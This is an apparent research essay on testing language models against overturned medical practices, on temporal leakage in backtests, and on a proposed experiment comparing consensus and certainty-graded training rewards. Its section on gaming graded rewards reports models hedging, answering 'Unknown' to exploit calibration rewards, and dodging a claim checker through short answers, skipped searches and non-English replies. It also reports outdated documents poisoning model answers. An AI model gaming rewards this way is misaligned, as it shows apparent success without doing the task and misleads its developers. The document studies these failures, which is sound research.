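Human raters can grade old evidence without seeing what came later if someone else prepares the files and the case isn't famous. Current language models are much harder to restrict because their training text includes the outcomes of most past cases. Telling models to ignore what they had learned after a given date left about half of their apparent advantage in place in the main test of this method. Models trained only on older text largely avoid the problem, but the existing ones are probably too weak to appraise a trial. The cleanest test of a strong model uses reversals that happen after its release, but few occur each year.

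### Building one case

Pentoxifylline for severe alcoholic hepatitis is a convenient example for this procedure because two societies published a grade for the drug and later rejected its use, and few people outside liver medicine know the outcome.

The first step is to write down a claim that later trials could contradict. In 2010, according to Gholami and colleagues, the American College of Gastroenterology suggested considering pentoxifylline for severe alcoholic hepatitis. In 2012, the European liver society recommended it as a first choice, but only for patients with severe disease and ongoing sepsis. The American panel relied on a trial that had found lower mortality, so a suitable claim is "In adults with severe alcoholic hepatitis, pentoxifylline lowers short-term mortality compared with placebo."

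The next step is to set a cutoff date, here the end of 2010, and search for every trial in print by then. This is slower than copying the guideline's reference list, but it can find trials the panel may have missed. The American college cited nine trials against the drug in 2018, and the European society had cited two of them in the drug's favor in 2012. If either of those two was in print by the end of 2010, it belongs in the file, whether or not the American panel used it.

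A researcher then describes each trial's patients, treatments, results and flaws. This person will probably know the outcome, so someone else has to do the grading, as in the blinded experiment by Gartlehner and colleagues. In that experiment, a research associate who took no part in the grading or analysis sent out the files.

### Printed grades or new ones?

The file can include the grade that a panel printed at the time, a new grade from blinded raters, or both. For pentoxifylline, the printed grades are level B on the American scale and "moderate" on the European one. Printed grades are easy to collect and free of hindsight, but they reflect the panel's mistakes, use many different scales and don't exist for older practices. New raters can grade every practice on the GRADE scale, including those from the 1970s, but they may already know the outcomes, which are now public.

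Hindsight bias is the tendency to see an outcome as more predictable once it has happened. A rater who knows that pentoxifylline failed may judge the single favorable trial obviously too small. The same rater might accept a trial of that size if the drug had later succeeded.

Removing all dates and the names of the drug, the researchers and the journal makes a case harder to recognize. But raters need to know who the patients were and what the trial measured to judge whether the evidence is indirect, so a researcher can't remove those details. Researchers who test language models on financial news face the same trade-off. According to *Do Large Language Models (LLMs) Understand Chronology?* (2025), masking reduces leakage there but may damage the meaning of the text.

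Masking won't work for famous cases. For example, any experienced rater who reads about tens of thousands of nurses, a drug taken after menopause and a 40% drop in heart disease will think of hormone therapy. A printed grade is safer for such cases, if one exists. For the rest, raters can say after grading whether they recognized the practice and how they think it turned out. Researchers can then analyze the unrecognized cases separately.

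Where a practice has both a printed grade and a new one, comparing the two can help detect hindsight. Suppose the new raters grade practices that were later reversed half a level lower than the printed grades on average, but agree with the printed grades for practices that survived. Either the raters noticed weaknesses that the original panels missed, or they knew which practices had failed. If the gap disappears among practices that no rater recognized, hindsight is the more likely explanation.

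### Finding practices that survived

Raters who know that every file describes a failure will mark everything down, so the set needs controls, meaning practices that later trials reaffirmed.

*A comprehensive review of randomized clinical trials in three medical journals* set aside 1,229 trials of established practices because their results were positive or inconclusive. The positive trials could supply controls once they have been checked against systematic reviews. The researchers checked the reversals this way but describe no such check for the positive trials. Without it, some of the "reaffirmed" practices will be treatments that did well in one trial by chance.

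A control for pentoxifylline would be another drug that a society recommended for a digestive or liver disease around 2010 and that a later trial supported. Researchers can match controls on date, specialty and type of treatment. They should not match on the amount or design of the earlier evidence, because a certainty rating measures those. Matching on them would make the two groups' ratings similar and push the C-index toward 0.5.

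With one control per reversal, half the practices in the set fail, far more than in medicine generally. This barely affects the C-index, which compares pairs, but it makes a simple Brier score misleading. A model that correctly expects one practice in ten to fail would look badly overconfident. If the field has nine surviving practices for each reversal, each control should count nine times in the Brier score.

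### Practices that nobody tested

Even a well-matched set contains only practices that someone chose to test. Suppose a field has 1,000 practices with high ratings. Doctors have specific doubts about 100 of them, of which 30 don't work. Of the other 900, 36 don't work. Researchers test 50 of the doubted practices and 50 of the others, and find about 15 failures in the first group and 2 in the second. The failure rate among tested practices is 17%, but the rate among all 1,000 is 6.6%. (The numbers are invented.)

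Weighting can correct for this if researchers know how likely each practice was to be tested in a trial. Nobody has measured that likelihood for medicine as a whole, but a practice's specialty, its cost and signs of controversy before the cutoff would probably help predict it.

The share of conclusions that appear to change can depend heavily on how untested ones are counted. Vladika and colleagues found 512 changed verdicts, which is 33% of the Cochrane questions with more than one version. Another 12,122 reviews in their data had never been updated, and including them lowers the share to 3.7%. The 33% figure is probably too high for medicine in general because review teams tend to update where new trials have appeared. The 3.7% figure comes from counting every conclusion that nobody revisited as if it had held up.

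A backtest should therefore leave untested conclusions unlabeled and record how long each has gone without a test. Some practices will still be mislabeled because the decisive trial was never published. Haslam and colleagues cite an estimate that 60% of negative trials go unreported, so a few of the controls may be unpublished reversals.

### When did the reversal happen?

A reversal can have three dates: when a contradicting trial appeared, when an updated review took it into account, and when a guideline changed. The earliest trials that the American college later cited against pentoxifylline were in print by 2012, and both societies changed their advice in 2018.

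The date of the first contradicting trial is sometimes too early. Gholami and colleagues note that the European Crohn's and Colitis Organization turned against early thiopurines after one trial with few patients and a wide confidence interval. A careful rater might have waited for more evidence. Studies of how medicine responds to contrary trials suggest that the guideline date is often too late.

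In *Persistence of Contradicted Claims in the Literature* (2007), Tatsioni, Bonitsis and Ioannidis studied what happened to the belief that vitamin E prevents heart disease. Two large observational studies in 1993 found about 40% less cardiovascular disease among people who took it, and a trial of 2,002 patients supported this finding in 1996. In January 2000, the HOPE trial found a relative risk of 1.05 (interval 0.95 to 1.16), which rules out any benefit close to 40%. The researchers sampled articles that cited either 1993 study and classified their attitude to vitamin E.

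| Year of the citing article | Favorable | Equivocal | Unfavorable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1997 | 77% | 21% | 2% |
| 2001 | 57% | 29% | 14% |
| 2005 | 50% | 16% | 34% |

Half of the articles were still favorable five years after HOPE. The sample somewhat overstates how long support lasted, because people who defend a claim are more likely to cite the studies behind it. But even among 2005 articles that cited HOPE, only 41% were unfavorable. Tatsioni and colleagues found the same persistence in the claim that beta-carotene prevents cancer, which trials had contradicted between 1994 and 1996. In 2006, 62.5% of the articles that cited the best-known paper supporting the claim were still favorable, and the favorable ones didn't discuss the contrary trials.

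Text written after a reversal can still support the old practice. The medical literature up to 2005, for example, includes many articles in favor of vitamin E that appeared after HOPE. If a language model trained on that literature recommended vitamin E, the cause could be those articles rather than any reward.

Specialist societies may be slower still. Cifu and Prasad describe them as particularly resistant to giving up contradicted practices, which fits the research on guidelines and editorials that Gholami and colleagues cite. Practice can also change before the guidelines do. *When taking a step back is a veritable leap forward* describes surgeons abandoning keyhole joint surgery for middle-aged and older patients while several international societies kept endorsing it.

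It makes sense to record all three dates. The trial and review dates show when the old answer became wrong, and the guideline date shows roughly when a consensus-matched grader would have stopped rewarding it. Between those points, consensus-matched scoring rewards a model for defending a practice that the evidence no longer supports. For pentoxifylline, that period could be as long as six years, depending on which trial a rater would accept as decisive.

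### How later knowledge reaches a model

A model released in 2026 was almost certainly trained on text about the 2018 guidelines, and even vague knowledge of them can improve its forecasts. Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, assume that leaked knowledge moves a forecast some fraction *w* of the way from what it would have been without leakage toward the true outcome. The error is then 1 − *w* times the error without leakage, so the Brier penalty is (1 − *w*)² times what it would have been.

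Suppose a model without later knowledge would give the pentoxifylline claim a 70% chance of holding up. The claim failed, so the penalty would be 0.70², or 0.49. If a faint memory of the failure moves the forecast 30% of the way to zero, the forecast becomes 49% and the penalty falls to 0.24. That is about half the reduction that full knowledge would give, even though a 49% forecast still looks uncertain.

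Under the same assumption, leakage raises a model's score most when the outcome was surprising and well covered in the training text. Famous reversals meet both conditions, so a test built around hormone therapy and vitamin E would be among the easiest to contaminate.

Another option is to search the web with a date filter, but the results often include later information. In *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026) took about 390 forecasting questions and used the date filters of Google and DuckDuckGo to search for pages from before each question opened. A language model then checked the pages for later information. For 71% of questions, Google returned at least one page with major later information, and for 41% it returned a page that revealed the answer. DuckDuckGo's figures were 81% and 55%. About 46% of Google's pages contained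 some later information when the cutoff was in 2021 or 2022, compared with 27% when it was in 2025, so a 2010 cutoff would probably be worse.

The leaks came from updated pages, sidebars with newer articles, wrong timestamps and revealing omissions. All four could affect a test question about pentoxifylline. For example, if a supposedly old page had an otherwise complete list of treatments for alcoholic hepatitis but left out the drug, that would strongly hint at the reversal.

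El Lahib and colleagues also measured the effect on scores, using 93 questions for which Google had returned a page with the answer. A model's mean Brier score was 0.24 with clean pages, the same as with no pages, and 0.11 with pages containing major leaks or the answer itself.

Filtering search results helps, though perhaps not enough. *OracleProto* (2026) describes a filter after which 137 of 10,000 sampled search results (1.37%) still contained a later fact. If a model reads 50 results for each case and leaks occur independently, about half of the cases will include at least one leak. Giving the model the same closed file as the human raters avoids searching altogether, but the model may still remember later facts from its training.

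The question itself can also reveal the answer. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) imagine testing a model in 2025 with a question from 2021: "Will Queen Elizabeth live to be 100 years old?" She would have turned 100 in 2026, so if the answer is already known in 2025, it must be no. Questions written after the event can be even easier to guess. Simple classifiers reached more than 80% accuracy on one set of yes-or-no questions that researchers generated from later news.

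A medical test set has the same weakness if its claims about failed practices are written differently from those about successful ones. In Tayebi Arasteh's collection, the reversal claims were much longer than most others, and at least one mentioned the trial that overturned the practice. It would help to have one person write all the claims to a fixed template, using only the earlier evidence. Researchers can then check whether a simple word classifier still identifies the reversals.

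### Telling a model to forget

The easiest remedy is an instruction such as "use only what was known before 2011". Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, tested this on nine models with 477 forecasting questions. Of these, 201 had outcomes that came before the earliest training cutoff among the models, and 276 had outcomes that came after the latest. The researchers told the models to use only knowledge from before January 2023. Models that could do this should have scored about equally well on both groups.

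The instruction closed 48% of the gap. It worked best on business questions, where it closed 91%, and worst on politics, where it closed 33%. Li and colleagues suggest that heavily reported events are harder to suppress, which would make famous medical cases harder to test this way. Models trained for step-by-step reasoning had a larger remaining gap than the others (0.086 against 0.064 in Brier score). Asking for written reasoning didn't solve the problem either. About 98% of the written explanations contained no reference to later events, so reading them would not have revealed the leak.

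Part of the remaining gap may not be leakage. Zhang and Stadie scored five leading models only on questions resolved after their training text ended, so the models could not have memorized any outcome. Four of the five still did better on the older questions, by as much as 0.061. A model's information gradually goes out of date after its training ends, which produces the same pattern as leakage. Zhang and Stadie prove that comparing scores from before and after the cutoff can't separate this effect from leakage without outside information. Their 0.061 is measured against human forecasts, so it isn't directly comparable with the gaps that Li and colleagues found, but it is close enough in size to make the 52% uncertain.

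Li and colleagues have a better comparison. On questions from late 2024, DeepSeek-V3.2, whose training text covered most or all of that period, had a Brier score of 0.136, while GPT-5.1, whose training text ended in September 2024, scored 0.204. On questions from after both models' training, their scores were similar. The newer text seems to have helped DeepSeek, whether it contained the outcomes or only the events leading up to them. In a backtest set in 2010, either kind of later information would be leakage.

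### Training only on old text

Developers can instead train a model only on text written up to the cutoff. In *DatedGPT*, Yan, Tang and colleagues (2026) built twelve such models, one for each year from 2013 to 2024, each with 1.3 billion parameters. The second stage of training teaches a model to follow instructions, usually with examples written by people or models with recent knowledge. Yan and colleagues had a modern model write the examples, but restricted it to words from a document of the right year and basic connecting words.

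In a test on financial headlines, the model with later training text predicted next-day share prices about 17% more strongly than the date-limited versions did. Small models can therefore reveal leakage, but they are a poor substitute for a strong model. On MMLU, a test of academic knowledge with four options per question, the 2013, 2017 and 2024 versions scored 23% to 24%, slightly below the 25% expected from guessing, so they are unlikely to be able to appraise a clinical trial.

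Even the earliest DatedGPT model has a cutoff date too late for the 2010 pentoxifylline case. Another family, ChronoGPT, has a version for the end of every year from 1999 to 2024, but its models are about the same size as DatedGPT's. *Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models* (2025), which introduced ChronoGPT's instruction-following versions, acknowledges that the date limits reduce performance.

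Date limits can fail as well. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) mentions a 13-billion-parameter model, built from historical text, that still contained later facts. *SciTBERT* (2026) describes a risk from the tokenizer, the component that splits text into pieces. If developers build it from recent text, a term that became common only later may get its own compact piece, a clue to its future importance.

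Weak date-limited models are still useful as a baseline. In *Reading or Remembering?*, Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Senthilkumar (2026) gave models the date of a quarter and asked whether the US economy had grown by more or less than 2%. Some models that could not have known most of the answers had a C-index as high as 0.64, apparently because they associated certain periods with growth. One date-limited system reached 0.79 on a similar question about interest rates. A score above chance (0.5) therefore doesn't prove that a model remembered the answers, and Arunkumar and colleagues recommend comparing a suspect model with date-limited ones on the same questions.

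In the medical version, the model would get a practice and a year, with no evidence, and judge whether the practice held up. If a current model does much better than date-limited ones, it has probably memorized some outcomes. A large difference in general ability would confound this comparison, though. Zhang and Stadie warn that a control model too weak to benefit from recent knowledge makes leakage look larger than it is.

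### Waiting for new reversals

The remaining option is to test a model on trials whose results are published after its release. *CT Open* (2026) does this for clinical trials in general. It sets questions in three-month windows and includes only trials with no public results before the cutoff. Current models struggle to predict the outcomes.

A model's release date is a safer boundary than its stated cutoff, the date when the developer says the training text ended. Paleka and colleagues found that one version of GPT-4o, with a stated cutoff of October 2023, could describe a meeting in November 2023 when told that its cutoff was later, though it may have guessed the date from earlier reports. Stated cutoffs can also be too late. Arunkumar and colleagues searched the training text of OLMo 2 and found that the Federal Reserve documents in it stopped about a year before the stated cutoff.

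Collecting new cases would be slow. *A comprehensive review* covered 15 years of two journals and seven years of a third, and its counts work out to about 36 reversals a year. With one control for each, a test set would grow by about 72 cases a year. Gartlehner and colleagues calculated that they needed 130 graded files for an 80% chance of detecting a medium-sized link between ratings and stability. At 72 cases a year, collecting 130 would take almost two years. The link they found was weak, so a real test would probably need more. Adding the three cancer journals that Haslam and colleagues searched would bring in about six more reversals a year and shorten the time needed to collect 130 cases to about 18 months.

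## What experiment would show whether graded rewards reduce lock-in?

No published experiment seems to have trained one copy of a model with rewards for matching the consensus and another with certainty-graded rewards, then tested both on conclusions that later trials overturned. The design proposed below trains five copies of a model on the same medical questions from before a cutoff date, but rewards each copy differently. Each copy then reads the trial that overturned a practice, and researchers record whether it still recommends that practice.

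### What comes closest

Some teams already reward medical models for how they handle evidence. FaithMed, by Zhang and colleagues, rewards the steps of evidence-based medicine. *EvidenceRL* (2026) describes a reward for diagnoses that are accurate and supported by the supplied context. *Med-R³* (2025) comes closer to a graded reward because it scores the documents a model retrieves by study design, with systematic reviews at the top and expert opinion at the bottom. None of the three tests whether a trained model stops giving a conclusion after a trial contradicts it.

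The best template is a forecasting study, *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (2026). Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues trained copies of one model, GPT-OSS-120B, on five different rewards, with the same starting weights, questions and number of training steps. The 7,076 training questions concerned news events, and the model saw only information from before each question's cutoff. On 965 other questions, the trained copies had mean Brier scores of 0.165 to 0.173, compared with 0.186 for the untrained model (lower is better). Always stating the average rate of "yes" outcomes, 28.5%, would have scored 0.204, so training on past outcomes can teach a model more than a general level of caution, at least about news.

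All five rewards were proper scoring rules, so in theory the best policy was the same under each. The copies' calibration errors still ranged from 0.043 to 0.095. Some of that spread could be chance, because the main comparison used one training run per reward. The copies' answers also differed in length by a factor of about seven, so the copies didn't use equal amounts of computing. A medical version would need several runs per reward and a record of answer length.

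### Five rewards for the same questions

Each training question would describe a practice and the evidence for it at the cutoff date. The model would say whether the practice works, choose one of the four certainty levels, and give a probability that the conclusion will hold. Every copy would earn the same small credit for getting the direction of the evidence right. The rest of the reward would differ:

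| Copy | What earns the rest of the reward |
|---|---|
| Consensus | Endorsing the conclusion accepted at the cutoff |
| Grade | Stating the certainty rating that the evidence warranted at the cutoff |
| Shuffled | Stating a rating that belongs to another question, chosen at random |
| Hedge | Stating "moderate certainty" every time |
| Probability | Stating a probability that scores well against changes in an earlier period |

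Comparing the consensus and grade copies answers the developer's practical question, but it can't show why one did better. The grade copy might benefit just from learning to mention uncertainty. The hedge copy learns this too, but never in response to the evidence, so if the grade copy did better than the hedge copy, that would show that doubting some conclusions more than others helps. The shuffled copy sees the same mix of ratings as the grade copy, attached to the wrong questions. If it did as well as the grade copy, the information in the ratings would not explain the benefit. The probability copy shows whether a model learns more from later results than from a panel's judgment.

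The shuffled copy may end up much like the hedge copy. If the ratings occur in the same proportions as in the 150 updated Cochrane reviews, and the reward falls by a third of a point for each level of error, a model that can't predict the rating earns 0.709 on average by always answering "low" and 0.704 by always answering "moderate", but only 0.5 by always answering "high" or "very low". It will probably settle on one of the middle levels. The shuffled copy is still worth training because a model that sees the same questions many times may memorize their ratings, and this copy would show the effect of memorizing arbitrary ratings.

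The training questions have to include practices that later failed, with their old evidence, because a reward can't lock in a conclusion it was never applied to. Testing on these practices measures lock-in directly. Researchers should also keep some overturned practices out of training and test on them to see whether a copy of the model has learned a general habit.

The probability copy's reward can favor confidence in practices that are later reversed. Suppose its training questions use the evidence from the end of 2010, its reward depends on what changed by the end of 2015, and the test uses reversals from 2016 onward. Every practice in the test survived until the end of 2015, so the reward would have favored confidence in all of them. Comparing this copy with the others is therefore fairest on the held-back practices. Its results on the trained practices are still worth reporting, because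 a developer who used this reward would face the same problem.

Leakage would harm the probability copy most. *AlphaBet* (2026) proves that a similar forecasting reward favors honest probabilities, but the proof assumes that no outcome information gets past the cutoff. A model that has memorized the outcomes could earn the reward by recalling them.

### Measuring updating without rewarding blanket doubt

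The main outcome is retention, the share of overturned practices that a copy still recommends after reading the trials that overturned them. A model that recommended nothing would have a perfect score of 0% retention, even if it had read none of the trials.

The experiment therefore also needs a measure of false abandonment, the share of reaffirmed practices that a copy declines to recommend after reading an equally strong trial in their favor. The model that recommends nothing would score 100% on this, the worst possible result. For both measures, the copy must answer "Would you recommend this practice?" with yes or no, because a judge could read "it may help, with low certainty" as either one.

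Suppose the consensus copy retains 60% of overturned practices and falsely abandons 5% of reaffirmed ones, while the grade copy retains 45% and falsely abandons 20%. The grade copy does better on retention, but only because it abandons more practices in both groups. It is no better at telling the groups apart, since both copies abandon overturned practices 35 percentage points more often than reaffirmed ones (40 minus 5, and 55 minus 20).

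Researchers can compare the copies on the same cases by counting every practice, not just those a copy recommended before it read the trial. The grade copy would presumably recommend fewer weakly supported practices to begin with, so counting only recommended practices would give each copy a different set of cases. Researchers can separately report the answers each copy gave before it read the trial.

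*Unanimously Wrong* (2026) describes a two-sided test of this kind. When several AI assistants agreed on a medical answer, the system searched for evidence against it and asked them to reconsider. They changed 3.3% to 5.5% of their correct answers and 14.0% to 26.5% of their wrong ones. Without the counter-evidence, asking them to reconsider changed nothing. The proposed experiment needs the same control because some models change their answers simply when asked again.

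The two measures together would still miss a model that believes whatever it read last. Such a model would drop a practice after an unfavorable trial and keep it after a favorable one, so it would score perfectly on both. Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger (2026), in *Stale-Document Poisoning*, show that this worry is realistic. They collected 317 reversals of official advice, 87 of them in medicine, and gave models either a current or an outdated document. Four open-weight models followed the current document in 97% to 100% of trials. But a single outdated document, with no instruction to trust it, overturned 30% of one Llama model's correct answers and 37% of one Qwen model's. GPT-5.5 abandoned 74 of 83 correct medical answers after reading an outdated document.

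A third set of prompts would help identify models that simply follow the latest document. Each prompt would pair a reaffirmed practice with a weak study against it, such as a small trial in which the people judging the results knew who had received the treatment. Such a model would stop recommending the practice, while one that appraises evidence should usually keep recommending it.

The prompts also shouldn't state that a trial overturned the practice. In another experiment, Ahmed and colleagues kept an old document the same and changed only the question's date. Models adjusted only modestly to the date, but when the prompt included when the old advice had stopped applying, the larger Qwen model made all 50 required switches. With a hint that strong, all five copies might update almost every time, leaving no difference to measure.

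The stated probabilities allow a finer measure. *Martingale Score* (2025) defines entrenchment as the extent to which a model's earlier belief predicts how its belief will change. If a model is 80% confident and can predict that new evidence will raise its confidence, it should already be more confident. A positive slope, meaning that confident beliefs tend to become more confident, indicates entrenchment. But in a test set where half the practices fail, even a perfect reader's confident beliefs would drop more often than usual, which lowers the slope. Researchers would have to weight the cases to match the real rate of failure before using this measure.

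### How a model can game a graded reward

Hedging is the easiest way for the grade copy to get reward without using the evidence. With the Cochrane proportions, it can get 71% of the maximum rating reward by always giving the rating "low". Giving credit only for an exact match would cut this to 32%, but a near miss would then score no better than a rating that was far off. Whichever formula they choose, researchers should check how the ratings are distributed. If nearly all of them are "low", the grade copy has become another hedge copy, and comparing it with the actual hedge copy is pointless.

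Training can avoid this collapse. Damani and colleagues rewarded their model for both correctness and calibration, and it then used the whole range of confidence, often giving values between 40% and 80%.

The results can be worse when a model controls whether its own answer is right. In *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter model on several rewards. The table shows its accuracy on questions from which they had removed some of the source text.

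| Reward | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 63% | 43% | 21% |
| Correctness minus Brier penalty | 63% | 42% | 20% |
| Correctness minus twice the Brier penalty | 53% | 23% | 10% |
| Correctness plus logarithmic score | 20% | 6% | 2% |
| Brier penalty only | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Under a pure calibration reward, the model could answer "Unknown" with a confidence of 0 on every question, which the grader scores as wrong but perfectly calibrated. Damani and colleagues saw this collapse when they rewarded calibration alone. When the penalty is too large relative to the credit for correctness, the model answers this way mainly on hard questions. But Damani and colleagues' larger model kept 59.5% accuracy under a reward for correctness plus a logarithmic score, so the model and the data also matter.

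In medicine, the hard questions would be the weakly supported conclusions, where the experiment most needs answers. Researchers can prevent the trick in the probability copy by fixing the claim in advance. A model can make its own answer wrong, but it can't make a later trial overturn a conclusion about pentoxifylline, so stating 0% lowers its score whenever the conclusion holds.

Missing answers need a penalty too. *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (2025) describes two possible Brier penalties, 1 and 0.25, for a model that fails to state a probability. The 0.25 penalty is the same as for stating 50%. No honest forecast has a higher expected penalty, but a completely unsure model would lose nothing by not answering.

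A model can also exploit a grader that reads free text. Ji, Kwak and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes a Medical Checker Trainable?*, used automatic checkers to reward a medical model for claims that its sources supported. One checker labeled more than 97% of claims "neutral", so the answers received nearly the same evidence reward and the model had nothing to learn from it. With a stronger checker, the model began writing very short answers. As the researchers blocked each shortcut, it switched to avoiding searches and then to answering in languages other than English, which the checker couldn't handle.

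Having the model choose from four fixed ratings removes most of these openings, since no checker has to interpret its wording. The hedge copy would still stop learning from the rating reward once all its answers say "moderate", because they would all earn the same amount. It could then look less locked in simply because training had changed it less, so researchers should record how far each copy moves from the starting model.

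### How many reversals the test needs

Suppose the consensus copy retains 60% of overturned practices and the grade copy 45%. If each copy sees different cases, the number needed per copy is

*n* = [1.96√(2*m*(1 − *m*)) + 0.84√(*a*(1 − *a*) + *b*(1 − *b*))]² / (*a* − *b*)²,

where *a* is 0.60, *b* is 0.45 and *m* is their average, 0.525. The 1.96 corresponds to a 5% significance level and the 0.84 to 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of this size. The numerator is (1.384 + 0.588)², or 3.89, and dividing by 0.0225 gives 173 cases per copy.

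Testing both copies on the same cases reduces the number needed. If the two copies' answers to each case were unrelated, about 176 cases in total would be enough, instead of 346. If the grade copy alone abandoned 20% of the practices, the consensus copy alone abandoned 5%, and the two agreed on the rest, about 85 would be enough. However, testing the grade copy against all four others, with a standard correction for multiple comparisons, raises the unpaired figure from 173 to 246 cases per copy.

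None of these figures allows for differences between training runs. Suppose retention varies between runs with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, and researchers train each copy three times. With 85 shared cases, the power then falls from 80% to a little over 60%, and adding more cases can't fully make up for having too few runs.

The assumed 60% is also a guess, and it may be much too high. In *Large language models show systematic failures in incorporating evolving medical knowledge*, Zeng, Zhan and colleagues (2026) tested models on 1,709 guideline changes, giving them the old recommendation and evidence from the updated guideline. Qwen3-4B, a small model, kept outdated content in only 5.9% of its answers. The rate was 10.7% when the strength or certainty of a recommendation had changed, which is the kind of change that matters most for graded rewards.

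| Rate for the consensus copy | Improvement to detect | Cases per copy, unpaired |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | A quarter lower (45%) | 173 |
| 10.7% | Half | About 400 |
| 5.9% | Half | About 760 |
| 5.9% | A quarter | About 3,500 |

Three differences from that study suggest that the proposed experiment would find more than 5.9%. The models in that study read the updated guidance itself, whereas readers of a trial report must work out what should change. About a third of the changes were additions, which often leave little old advice to keep. Nobody had trained Qwen3-4B to endorse the old advice. In *Unanimously Wrong*, by contrast, the assistants kept 73.5% to 86% of their wrong answers after seeing counter-evidence, although some of that evidence may have been weak. Because these estimates are so far apart, a pilot with about 50 cases should come before any serious calculation of sample size.

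When outright retention is rare, a measure that counts partial updates as well would need fewer cases. Qwen3-4B recognized 90.8% of the changes but fully applied only 58.5%. GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest model that Zeng and colleagues tested, recognized 98.0% and fully applied 77.9%. If the consensus copy failed to apply changes fully in 41.5% of its answers, as Qwen3-4B did, detecting a one-quarter reduction in that rate would take about 340 cases per copy.

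### Are there enough cases?

| Source | Cases | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| *A comprehensive review* | 396 reversals, 209 confirmed by a systematic review | No certainty ratings from before the trials |
| Ahmed and colleagues | 87 medical reversals | Include advice that authorities only narrowed |
| Gholami and colleagues | 7 recommendations that trials overturned | Too few |
| Updated Cochrane reviews | 37 changed conclusions with earlier ratings | Only 2 had a high rating |
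| Vladika and colleagues | 512 changed verdicts | Few are medical reversals |

The 209 confirmed reversals would be enough for a paired comparison if blinded raters first graded the earlier evidence for each. Holding back half of them leaves about 104 for measuring lock-in directly, which is enough only if the copies' answers are closely related. These cases are also probably in most current models' training data. Waiting for 85 new reversals, at about 36 a year, would take more than two years, and waiting for 173 would take almost five.

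High-certainty conclusions are far scarcer. In the Cochrane sample, 2 of 29 changed. At that rate, finding 20 changed conclusions would take about 290 updated reviews, but given the confidence interval around the rate, the range is from about 90 to more than 2,000. Nussbaumer-Streit and colleagues cite earlier research in which 20% of high-certainty outcomes changed substantially, and at that rate about 100 reviews would be enough. The 29 reviews came from a little over five years of Cochrane updates, so collecting 290 at the same pace would take more than 50 years. Researchers would have to add reviews from other publishers or accept a very rough answer about high ratings.

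Training needs even more questions than testing. Turtel and colleagues used about 7,000, while *Empirical evaluation of fundamental principles* found only 207 Cochrane reviews with usable ratings before and after an update. The consensus and grade copies could also train on reviews that nobody has updated, but the probability copy can train only on reviews whose later result is known. Either all five copies train on a small set, or the probability copy trains on fewer questions than the others, which would confound the comparison.

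The choice of starting model is just as constrained. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) lists several families of models trained only on text from before a given date. ChronoGPT's yearly versions cover the right dates for medicine, but they are small. The larger models' training text ends too early. *Time Machine Experiments* (2026) describes Talkie, a 13-billion-parameter model trained only on pre-1930 text, which predates nearly all randomized trials in medicine. *ProgressGym* (2024) offers 18 models of up to 70 billion parameters for studying how AI might lock in moral values, but it divides history by century, which is far too coarse here.

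Researchers could start with a cheaper experiment that uses invented practices. They would write evidence files for several hundred drugs that don't exist, train the five copies on them, and then show each copy an invented trial. No model could remember the outcomes, and they could create as many cases as the power calculation required. They could also match the failure rates in the Cochrane data, 7% for high ratings and 29% for the rest. This would show whether rewarding agreement causes lock-in at all, and whether graded rewards reduce it when the ratings carry some information. It couldn't show whether real panels' ratings were informative enough, so researchers would still need to test the real reversals.

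### Does lock-in move to the grading rules?

A graded reward still trains a model to agree with a rating. The model may learn to defend the rules that produced that rating instead of defending hormone therapy, and those rules can be wrong or go out of date.

*Med-R³* ranks study designs in an order that shows how this could happen. In 1998, a reward that strictly followed this order would have favored the pooled analysis of observational hormone studies over the randomized trial that found no overall protection. GRADE, by contrast, would have started the pooled studies at low certainty. A model trained with the cruder reward might keep favoring such analyses in every field of medicine.

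Models may also learn the conventions of one grading system instead of how to judge evidence in general. The classifier that Tayebi Arasteh trained on two grading systems didn't generalize to a third, but that experiment involved no rewards, so it's only weak evidence of this problem.

The best reply is that grading rules are easier to inspect than conclusions. GRADE has a few rules, while a medical model learns many thousands of conclusions. An error in a rule also leaves a pattern that researchers can find. For example, anyone with the published Cochrane counts could notice that very-low-certainty results stayed stable far more often than users of the ratings expected.

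This reply seems right but incomplete, because a wrong rule can distort every conclusion that depends on it, while a wrong conclusion about one drug mostly affects that drug. Inspection also helps only if the inspectors are independent of the model. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) analyzes mathematically what happens when they aren't. In its model, an AI system learns from people's beliefs, and the people then treat its answers as fresh evidence, so everyone counts the same evidence more than once. With *N* − 1 people, the group settles on a false belief if (*N* − 1) × *s* × *t* is greater than 1, where *s* is the weight the system gives each person's belief and *t* is the weight each person gives the system's. With 100 people, it is enough for both weights to be just above 0.1.

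The mathematical model leaves out fact-checking and other outside corrections, so the threshold shouldn't be taken literally. But the same loop could form if guideline panels used AI to rate evidence and developers then trained the next model on the panels' ratings. The probability reward is less exposed to this loop because its outcomes come from new trials, although someone still has to decide what counts as a change.

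Researchers can test directly for lock-in to the grading rules by giving the grade copy a revised rule after training and asking it to grade evidence that the revision affects. The revised rule could come from the simplified 2025 version of GRADE, which drops one reason for raising a rating. If the copy kept using the old rule despite being given the new one, lock-in would have moved to the grading rules.

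### Results that would count for and against

The experiment would support graded rewards most clearly if the grade copy retained far fewer overturned practices than the consensus copy, with little or no increase in false abandonment. The grade copy would also have to beat the hedge and shuffled copies and keep most of its advantage on practices held back from training.

A graded reward encourages doubt about practices with low ratings and confidence in those with high ones, so the grade copy's advantage over the consensus copy should be largest for overturned practices that had low ratings and close to zero for those that had high ratings. An equally large advantage in both groups would suggest that the grade copy had become more skeptical in general. If the grade copy endorsed overturned practices with high ratings more strongly than the consensus copy did, the reward would have made lock-in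 worse where doctors are least likely to suspect it.

If the hedge copy did as well as the grade copy, developers could get the same benefit by training a model to sound less sure, and would have little reason to pay anyone to grade evidence. It would also count against graded rewards if retention fell but false abandonment rose by the same amount, because patients would lose treatments that work.

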